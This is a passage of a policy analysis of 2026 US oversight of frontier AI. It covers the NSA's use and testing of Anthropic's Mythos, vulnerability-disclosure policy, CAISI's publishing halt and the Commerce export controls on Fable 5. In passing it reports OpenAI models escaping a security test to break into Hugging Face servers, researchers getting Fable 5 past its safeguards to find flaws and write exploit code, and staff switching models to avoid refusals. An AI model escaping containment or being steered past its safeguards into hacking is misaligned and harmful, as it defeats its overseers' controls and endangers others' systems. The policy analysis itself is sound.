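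Some objections depend on the NSA leading the process. A designation brings a request for early access, so the agency that sets the threshold can expect to see more models if it sets it low. The NSA hacks foreign networks and already uses versions of Mythos, so it has more to gain from this than a standards office would. The order also doesn't address operational use, and this omission is much more serious when the tester has operations in which to use the model. A civilian lead agency would reduce both problems, as long as it didn't just pass the models on to the NSA.

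Hickok also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. The NSA promoted a random-number generator that it could probably break, so those governments have more reason to be wary of it than of CAISI. But NIST, a civilian agency, published that generator, so a civilian certifier might not reassure them either.

### Proposals to change the order

The Federation of American Scientists would keep most of the order but separate setting the standard from checking models against it. The Pentagon would designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Many of their staff already have the security clearances and facilities for the work. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services after an outside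 assessment.

Since a good tester can draw more hacking ability out of a model than a poor one, a second team would be useful even if everyone at the NSA were impartial. The centres don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they work under Pentagon contracts, so the plan protects against industry capture much better than against political capture. An assessor that also reported to Congress would have more freedom to disagree.

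The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function, so a power company could see whether it qualified and ask why officials had rejected it. An adversary would learn almost nothing about the tests from the published criteria. This is probably the easiest improvement, and it would help no matter which agency was in charge.

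The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would replace this arrangement with a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, argues that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national-security agencies. The June export controls and the withheld framework suggest that moving oversight out of those agencies would not be enough to open it to public view and questioning.

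The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to subject that power to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, whichever law the president uses. The Computer Security Act of 1987 similarly required the president to tell Congress when he overruled the civilian standards agency. A comparable rule for AI could let the NSA keep its classified benchmark while requiring it to tell cleared members of Congress which models it had designated, how long it had kept them and whether anyone had used them for anything other than testing.

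## The NSA as evaluator, user and buyer of the same models

The NSA was already using one of the best hacking models in existence when, in June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave the agency's director the power to designate dangerous models. Axios had reported in April that the NSA had Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then sharing with only about 40 organisations. Anthropic had publicly named 12 of them, not including the NSA. Meanwhile, the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was arguing in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security.

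### What the NSA does with Mythos

Press reports differ on how the NSA has used Mythos. In June the Financial Times reported that the agency was using it for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers there to adapt it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It was unclear whether those engineers took part in live operations. The New York Times was more cautious in August. According to Defense One's summary, officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Looking for weaknesses in a foreign network is different from breaking into it, so the public evidence for actual attacks with Mythos comes mainly from the Financial Times report.

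The defensive tests led Senator Warner to remark that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) described the result more modestly, saying the NSA found multiple vulnerabilities in its own systems. *AI prolomila systémy NSA během několika hodin* (2026), an article on the Czech technology site Letem světem Applem, says without naming a source that the NSA ran a controlled test in which Mythos worked alongside other specialised tools. If that is right, the result partly reflects the NSA's skill at using the model.

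In May, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, let the NSA continue using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's designation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. The White House made the exception because the classified networks had too few of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the newest versions of ChatGPT needed. Mythos could also run on older chips. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon didn't cover the NSA either, so for a time the agency had few alternatives to Anthropic, even though its own department had blacklisted the company.

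The contract Anthropic and the government were finalising that month left out the "any lawful use" wording the Pentagon had demanded. White House officials didn't think intelligence agencies needed it, and the agencies accepted limits on surveillance of Americans because the law already restricts them heavily. The White House wanted the contract to be a model for other companies. This weakens the Pentagon's case that such limits make a supplier impractical to work with, at least for intelligence work.

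### Orders to adopt the best models

The NSA was already interested in leading models when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. The memorandum tells defence and intelligence agencies, including the NSA, to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies and to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". The agencies had until early October to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for making the government dependent on single vendors.

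The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system they rely on or change it without the government's approval. A commander would reasonably want this, but it would take away a supplier's strongest way to enforce a limit on surveillance, which is to cut off the customer. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. They must report these to two White House advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

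Besides being a customer of the AI companies, the NSA is also their security adviser and examiner. Through its AI Security Center, it must help willing companies protect their models, for example by sharing threat intelligence, running joint security tests and helping to vet employees. With the DNI, it must also write standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the text only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The ban adds little, since unlawful surveillance was already illegal, and the unclassified text leaves enforcement to commanders and agency heads. It also provides for a classified annex, which may contain stricter or looser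 rules.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was "going to take advantage of that". Defense One noted that he didn't say which companies were cooperating or whether any had provided an unreleased model. His remark covered the agency both as a customer, which uses a company's service or runs its own copy of a model, and as an evaluator, which receives a model for security tests.

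Kosiba also promised that people would "double-, triple-check" what the models produce to make sure the NSA complied with the law. Human review could catch a model that wrongly identifies someone, but it protects less well against a manager who wants an improper search, because the reviewers work for the same agency.

The intelligence agencies also need computing power to adopt these models. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy them advanced chips. Congress still had to approve the money, but officials were already moving $800 million from other programmes to buy capacity sooner. Even with the full amount, the agencies would have to wait for contractors to build secure data centres that could power and cool the chips.

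The $9 billion is 900 times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. The comparison is rough, because the intelligence agencies need the chips for their operations as well as for tests. But a civilian office on that budget couldn't repeat the NSA's most expensive experiments, so it would often have to accept the results without checking them.

### Going easy on a supplier

A buyer that depends on a model has a reason not to find anything seriously wrong with it. Suppose the NSA's analysts use one company's model every day and the company submits the model's successor for testing. An alarming result could lead officials to restrict the new model, and the NSA might lose a tool it badly wants. Something like this happened in June, when parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because the administration had imposed restrictions on Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after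 White House imposes limits*). The NSA regained access only when the administration lifted the restrictions.

The NSA also has a reason to be strict, since designations bring it offers of early access. An inspector general could compare the agency's designations with its contracts to check whether it was lenient with its own suppliers and strict with other companies. Journalists couldn't make that comparison because the designations and contracts are mostly secret.

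The little evidence available suggests that the NSA has been candid. General Joshua Rudd, the agency's director, apparently told Warner about a test that embarrassed the NSA and made its supplier's product look dangerous. According to the Czech article, the export controls on Anthropic came one day after that test, although other accounts attribute them to a dispute over the model's safeguards. If the test did contribute, the NSA lost access to the model partly because of a result it had reported itself. That would be a good sign, but it is a single case, reported second-hand.

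Buying from several companies would reduce the conflict of interest, because the NSA would lose less by being strict with any one of them. The memorandum helps here. But having several suppliers helps only if their models can run on the NSA's classified computers, which is another reason the chip shortage mattered.

### Keeping software flaws secret

Hackers prize "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about. When the NSA finds one, it can tell the maker, who will usually release a patch that protects the program's users. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign systems, but that leaves Americans who run the same program exposed.

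The best-known failure came almost a decade before Mythos. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Someone obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

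The U.S. government decides what to do with such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's interest in fixing or using a flaw. Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should disclose a newly discovered flaw unless they can show an overriding interest in using it.

An agency submits the flaw to a review board with members from ten departments and agencies. The Pentagon (including the NSA), the CIA and the DNI's office have seats, but so do seven civilian bodies:

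- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Justice Department
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Energy Department
- the Commerce Department
- the White House budget office

The NSA also runs the board's secretariat, which circulates the submissions and keeps the records.

The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and whether a patch would solve the problem. It weighs these against how useful the flaw is for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether the agencies could get the same information another way. It also considers the effect on relations with companies and foreign governments. Members vote if they can't agree, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

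Some flaws are exempt from this review because the government obtained them under agreements that restrict disclosure, or because they involve sensitive operations. In Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called the exemption for such agreements a potential loophole, since they are reportedly very common. The exemption could matter for AI because Executive Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure requirements when a developer gives the government a model. Those requirements would probably protect the developer's own secrets. But if an agreement covered everything the model produced, the NSA could argue that flaws the model found in other companies' software were also exempt from review.

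The process is also easy to change. Andi Wilson, a policy analyst quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), warned that it was "policy not law" and that any administration could rewrite it. Senators from both parties had proposed putting it into law that year, but Congress didn't pass their bill.

The NSA does disclose many flaws. In 2015 it said it had disclosed more than 91% of those that went through its internal review, though it didn't say whether it had used them first. The government's first public count, for 2023, listed 39 disclosures through the equities process, including 10 flaws that the board had considered in earlier years. Mythos Preview found thousands. If the NSA found 3,000 flaws in a year and the board spent ten minutes on each, it would need 500 hours, or more than 12 full working weeks, and the charter expects it to meet about once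 a month. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who was the White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, argue that the process needs to change because of AI. They also note that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

AI strengthens the argument for disclosure because other countries can use it to find the same flaws. The paper featured in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) points to flaw-finding AI tools in both the United States and China. If the NSA kept 100 flaws secret and each had a 5% chance of being found by someone else within a year, others would find about five. If better models raised that chance to 50%, others would find about 50 and could use each one against Americans until somebody patched it.

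But the NSA would also have more to lose from disclosure. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos*, an opinion article, predicts that intelligence agencies will lose sources as companies use AI to find and patch flaws the agencies already exploit. The agencies will then want new flaws to replace the old ones, just as the NSA gains early access to the models best at finding them.

The NSA can't keep a flaw secret from a company that finds it independently. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with software makers partly for this reason. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Anthropic's programme as an attempt at a private version of the equities process, which the government uses to decide whether to disclose flaws or keep them secret. Ben Buchanan, one of the experts interviewed, advises Anthropic. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in widely used open-source software, and no review board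 had to approve the fix.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The executive order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury must run in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It collects reports from government and industry, checks them and coordinates patches. Unlike the equities process, it has no stated role in deciding whether the government should keep a flaw secret to use for hacking.

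SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that officials at the launch didn't specify which agency would run Gold Eagle each day or how it would protect sensitive data. ExecutiveGov's later article, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains that the software removes duplicate reports and sends the valid ones to CISA's existing disclosure system, which helps makers fix flaws before the public learns of them. The civilian lead matters because an outside researcher's report goes first to an agency whose job is to get the flaw fixed.

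However, the order doesn't explain how the two processes fit together. It doesn't require the NSA to send Gold Eagle the flaws it finds with Mythos, so the agency could presumably submit them to the equities board first and keep any that the board allowed. It also doesn't prohibit the NSA from using a flaw reported to Gold Eagle while the flaw remains unpatched, which could be days or weeks. The Defense Department participates in Gold Eagle, so the gap is more than theoretical, although there is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited it.

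Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, warned in American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* about sharing flaws without knowing who will get the data and "what it can be used for". A bank that fears misuse may report fewer flaws, leaving other banks exposed to them. A short rule against using reported flaws for offence would address much of this concern. It would do little to limit the NSA's offensive work, since most of those flaws will soon have patches anyway.

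### Learning a model's abilities first

Whoever tests a model learns what it can do before anyone else outside the company. The NSA should keep this knowledge from foreign targets, because surprising them is part of its job. But American overseers need it, because the surveillance court approves search rules based partly on what the government tells it about its tools, and a congressional committee can't ask about an ability it has never heard of.

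Suppose NSA testers found that a new model could reliably identify people from anonymous location records. The agency could spend weeks planning how to use this ability while the court and Congress still assumed that such records were hard to trace. When they eventually asked questions, they would depend on the NSA for most of the technical answers. Warner learned about the Mythos test in much this way, from the director of the agency that ran it.

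A civilian evaluator such as CAISI would have no intelligence targets, so it would have less use for the head start. But the NSA would probably learn of the result quickly, since any sensible civilian lead would consult it about hacking. A duty to notify cleared members of Congress would be a more reliable safeguard, especially if the NSA had to notify them before first using a model for anything except testing. Such notice would reveal nothing to the NSA's foreign targets.

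### Expertise and internal walls

Defenders of the NSA's role can reply that the people who use hacking tools know best how to test them, and that only an agency with classified networks can find out whether a model can break into them. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) gives a related private-sector example. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff investigated, the safety controls on commercial models blocked their work because it contained real attack commands. The staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

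Someone who had never handled a break-in might not think to test for that problem. Ondrejka works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges the company's commercial interest in wider access. His example still supports giving experienced defenders full-strength models and a large part in testing them, but it doesn't show that their agency should also set the threshold or control who sees the results. Ondrejka himself wants access that others can verify and audit.

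The NSA could try to separate its evaluators from its hackers and buyers. The evaluators would have their own managers and budget, contract officials wouldn't see draft results, and nobody could use a test copy of a model in an operation. Financial regulators require similar separation at banks, so that the people who sell a company's shares don't influence the analysts who rate them. Separation could help with favouritism towards suppliers and misuse of test copies. It would do less about unpatched flaws, because somebody would still have to decide whether to disclose the flaws that evaluators find.

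The AI Security Center would be the obvious place for such a wall, but the public evidence suggests that its staff work closely with users. Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, set up a joint task force to speed up the use of commercial models on highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of its technical expertise comes from the AI Security Center, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which summarises a Politico report. The task force has good reason to draw on the centre, since it has to work out how to deploy the models safely, but this puts the centre's experts on a project whose purpose is adoption.

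The centre also belongs to the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, which handles both intelligence collection and cyberdefence, as Defense One reported. No published rule separates the centre's evaluators from the rest of the agency. The NSA may have classified rules, but companies and the public cannot know how strict they are.

Nobody has shown that any of these conflicts biased a designation. But no designation is publicly known, so outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has been impartial.

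Even a strict wall between evaluators and hackers would not apply to Rudd. The executive order gives the decision to him personally as the NSA's director, and he also commands the hackers who would benefit from early access. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1974 by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, but the government could try something smaller first. Evaluators could send their findings to Rudd and, at the same time, to CISA's director, whom he already has to consult. Rudd would still make the decision, but an official outside the Pentagon would know if he had departed from his experts' advice.

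## The Commerce Department's AI centre under White House pressure

Sending the NSA's findings to a civilian official is useful only if that official is free to act on them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has the skills to check at least some of the NSA's work. But during 2026, White House officials stopped it from publishing, became involved in running it and planned to take control of its senior staff. These actions are the best recent evidence that an overseer isn't independent just because it is in a civilian department.

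### Three names and no statute

The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, on President Biden's instructions, and it began work the following year. Congress never established it in law, so a new administration could change its purpose without a vote. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did this in June 2025, when he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later, the White House stopped the office from publishing amid its own national-security concerns.

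The office kept testing models even though observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, taking its new name from President Trump's preferred term for AI.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also said the government had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect Lutnick's directives and the president's AI plan. NIST, CAISI's parent, didn't explain what had changed, but the terms on which CAISI tests models evidently now reflect the secretary's priorities.

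The agreements allowed tests in classified settings, and experts from across government could take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, which has included the NSA since it began in 2024. Civilian leadership therefore never excluded the security agencies, which could work alongside CAISI's testers without controlling who saw the results. Senator Budd and others later asked for roughly this arrangement.

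Within days the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. At the time, the administration was arguing over which agency should lead, and a leaked draft of the president's order would have given CAISI a formal mandate. The order he signed in June doesn't mention CAISI.

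CAISI also lost two leaders in a few months. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it, and then dropped him. Axios repeated reports that officials pushed him out after four days, while Mitchell's sources said he was still completing his paperwork. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court that month, so his work there may have counted against him. The department could also have been sincerely worried about him testing his former colleagues' work, but it would have known his employment history when it chose him.

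His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and in November the head of NIST was still acting director. A part-time leader with a $10 million budget can't easily argue with the White House.

### The instruction to stop publishing

In early June, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. CAISI could continue testing and share its results inside the government. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the newspaper named the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible.

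The officials were reportedly worried that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a fair reason to withhold some details, since a report on exactly how a model breaks into a bank would help a criminal choose which model to use, but it doesn't justify stopping every report. CAISI had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models, so withholding reports on their weaknesses mostly hurts the businesses that might use them.

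On 26 June Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Lutnick, whose department owns CAISI, received only a copy. Four days later Budd publicised the request in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Any reply from either man led to no publicly visible change. In August Congress was asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the office.

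The halt also continued past the most obvious time to end it, the completion of the testing framework required by the order. Officials said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but CAISI was still not publishing three months later. A temporary pause with no end date is hard to tell from a ban, and without a statute nobody outside the executive branch could insist on a date.

### Who the staff answer to

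The White House's role in CAISI may have begun well before the halt, at Lutnick's invitation. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information, says that Lutnick had asked Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the office with him about six months earlier, in April. If that is right, the two men Budd wrote to were already helping to run it.

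The same October report described a plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press about the informal reporting line. Their account is consistent with the plan, but neither establishes whether the three officials had moved.

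There is a good argument for the move. Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and people who make such decisions ought to hear from competent testers first. CAISI may also find it easier to get money if it takes part in these discussions. There is no sign of this yet, as the Associated Press still gave its budget as $10 million in November.

CAISI's closeness to the White House would do less damage if CAISI could publish its findings. A tester that reports unwelcome findings to the president's advisers and then publishes them has both influence and independence. Without publication, an adviser who dislikes a finding can ask for another draft, and nobody outside would know. No evidence has emerged that this has happened. But an informal reporting line leaves few documents for an inspector general or congressional committee to examine, and freedom-of-information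 law doesn't cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the president.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. CAISI's case suggests that an administration can do this with a civilian agency nearly as easily as with the NSA.

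### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Another part of the Commerce Department acted far more forcefully. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government heard about it.

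At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

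Export controls can apply to people inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, DiNapoli explains, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department normally changes its export rules after public notice and comment, but it can avoid that delay by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. It has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Anthropic case the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

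DiNapoli considered the legal framework plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. But the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter restricted foreigners from every country, while the regulation it cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick didn't identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. He also relied on a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An exception for widely distributed software gave Anthropic a plausible defence.

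On 18 June, members of the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process described in the emerging-technology law (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). By his account, the department could pull a model from the market without formally consulting the NSA, CISA or anyone else outside the department.

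The administration blames Anthropic for the export controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials complain that the company dismissed their first warnings, even though they had told it that this release would be the first test of the president's new order. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Only a few people heard those calls, but the government's version is harder to credit because it published neither the letter nor its reasons.

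The technical dispute is clearer, though most of the evidence comes from the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. The officials who spoke to Fox Business believed that the workaround had unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, but if Anthropic's tests were sound, it had not.

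### Why the NSA lost the model, and how it came back

The letter was about foreigners, but parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 because of it. DiMolfetta traces this to how the agency got the model. Its "red teams", which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly used it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners, and lost it when Anthropic shut the model off. Older versions may have remained available under other arrangements. The country's most powerful signals-intelligence agency was an outside partner whose access depended on another department's decision.

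The same article casts doubt on Senator Warner's story about Mythos and the classified systems. A US official told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood the NSA's director, and that the work was part of an authorised exercise to test internal networks. The official may have wanted to calm people down, but this account still makes Warner's version uncertain.

The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. The letter allowing this, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), noted that the company had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on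 Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. The NSA's access problem also ended.

Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier and fuller access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and a large amount of computing power for government tests and research. The suspension didn't produce all of this, since some of it continued earlier cooperation.

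Commercial pressure probably helped. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and investors would dislike the risk that officials could turn off its best products at will.

### A stronger lever than the Pentagon's

Anthropic faced two government departments in four months and treated them very differently.

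| | Pentagon's supply-chain designation | Commerce Department's export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who lost the product | Pentagon users and defence contractors, mainly | Every user of two models |
| Anthropic's first response | Refused the terms and sued | Complied the same evening |
| How long it lasted | Partly in force after nine months | 18 days |
| What Anthropic gave | Nothing on its two limits | Early access, staff and computing power |

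The difference lies partly in what the departments wanted. Anthropic had always been willing to let officials test its models, but the Pentagon was asking it to abandon two commitments it cared about. The letter also affected the company's ordinary customers. It came with a threat of criminal charges, which PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays from a Bloomberg report. A wilful breach of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

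The courts would also have been less help. Judge Lin temporarily suspended one of the Pentagon's two designations in March and struck it down in her final ruling in August, partly because it broke the general rules for agency decisions. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from those rules, including the one that lets people challenge an agency in court. Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded his powers, but those claims are harder to win, and a company losing sales every day may not want to wait for a ruling.

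A president who wanted to punish a developer could therefore act most quickly through a civilian department. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that some suspect Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon played a part in the June letter, and that the administration's allies deny this. The timing is suggestive, but Amazon's report is enough to explain the letter. There is also no public sign that officials used the suspension to remove Anthropic's limits on surveillance.

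This somewhat weakens the case against having a security agency lead oversight. One fear is that an overseer will use its power over releases to extract concessions, and the Commerce Department has already come closer to doing so than the NSA has. However, the NSA could have used such concessions in its own operations, and CAISI has no operations. Because CAISI has no spies to supply, its early access to a model is less useful to a president who wants to misuse it, unless he orders CAISI to pass the model on.

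Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. CAISI would have been the natural source of those facts. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI was under orders not to publish, so the public has only Anthropic's account of the findings.

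### Would an independent commission do better?

Congress could move the testers from the Commerce Department to a commission whose members serve fixed terms. Laws have traditionally protected such commissions by letting the president remove a member only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) after President Roosevelt fired a commissioner over policy.

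The Court has been narrowing the precedent for years. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it refused to extend the protection to an agency with a single director, and it described the 1935 case as covering expert, bipartisan panels that don't wield substantial executive power. In May 2025 it let Trump keep two fired members of labour and civil-service boards out of office while their cases continued, but suggested that the Federal Reserve was different.

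*Trump v. Slaughter* put the FTC's own protection in question. In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, and said her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He didn't accuse her of neglecting her duties. A trial judge ruled for her in July. In September the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let him keep her out for the time being, and agreed to decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and whether a court can order a fired official's return at all. When it heard the case in December 2025, most of the justices sounded sympathetic to the president.

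If the Supreme Court overturns *Humphrey's Executor*, Congress can't rely on fixed terms to protect a commission with power over AI releases. Even if the Court preserves it, a regulator that could license models or block their sale would be a weak candidate for protection under *Seila Law*, because those are substantial executive powers. A body that only tested models and gave advice would have a better claim, but it couldn't stop a release.

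The second question, whether courts can reinstate a fired official, could matter just as much. If they can't, a commissioner whom the president fires unlawfully may win her salary, but the president still gets a vacant seat. Similarly, Judge Reyes found the firing of the inspectors general unlawful but didn't reverse it.

A commission can also become less independent of the president without anyone being fired. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, among the leaders of a group that reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Protection from removal doesn't stop a commissioner from joining such a group willingly, as Ferguson did.

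Congress could get around the removal problem by putting a second set of testers in its own branch. The GAO already answers to Congress, and the president can't fire its head. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The GAO therefore couldn't approve or ban a model, but it could test one and publish the results. For a country worried about secret misuse, testing and publishing may be more valuable than the power to approve or ban, provided a law requires developers or agencies to hand over the models.

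### What the companies can do to a tester

Political capture explains the publishing halt. Industry capture works through other channels, and the evidence for it at CAISI is mixed.

At the most basic level, CAISI depends on companies for access to their models. It can't demand a model from a company that stops cooperating, so if it evaluates harshly, it might see fewer models the next year. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power adds to this dependence, because CAISI can't easily afford to run the largest models by itself. Testers may do better work with a company engineer beside them, but after weeks of working together they may also find it awkward to fail the company's product.

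Companies have also lobbied for the office. OpenAI called for the government to strengthen CAISI just before the publishing halt, and the Associated Press reported that it also asked for more money for the office. A developer gains from a respected tester because its approval reassures customers, and a captured tester would soon lose that respect, so this kind of support doesn't prove capture. But it is a warning sign if a company wants a bigger tester and opposes giving it any power. Anthropic, at least, has asked for regulation that would bind both it and its competitors.

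Some of the institute's senior staff have also worked for leading AI developers. Paul Christiano, hired in 2024 to lead its work on AI safety, had been a researcher at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, later joined Anthropic. Burns would have come from the same two companies. Few people outside the leading developers know how to test frontier models, so a ban on hiring from them would leave CAISI with less expertise. It would be easier to require officials to stay out of decisions about a former employer and to wait before joining a company whose models they had tested.

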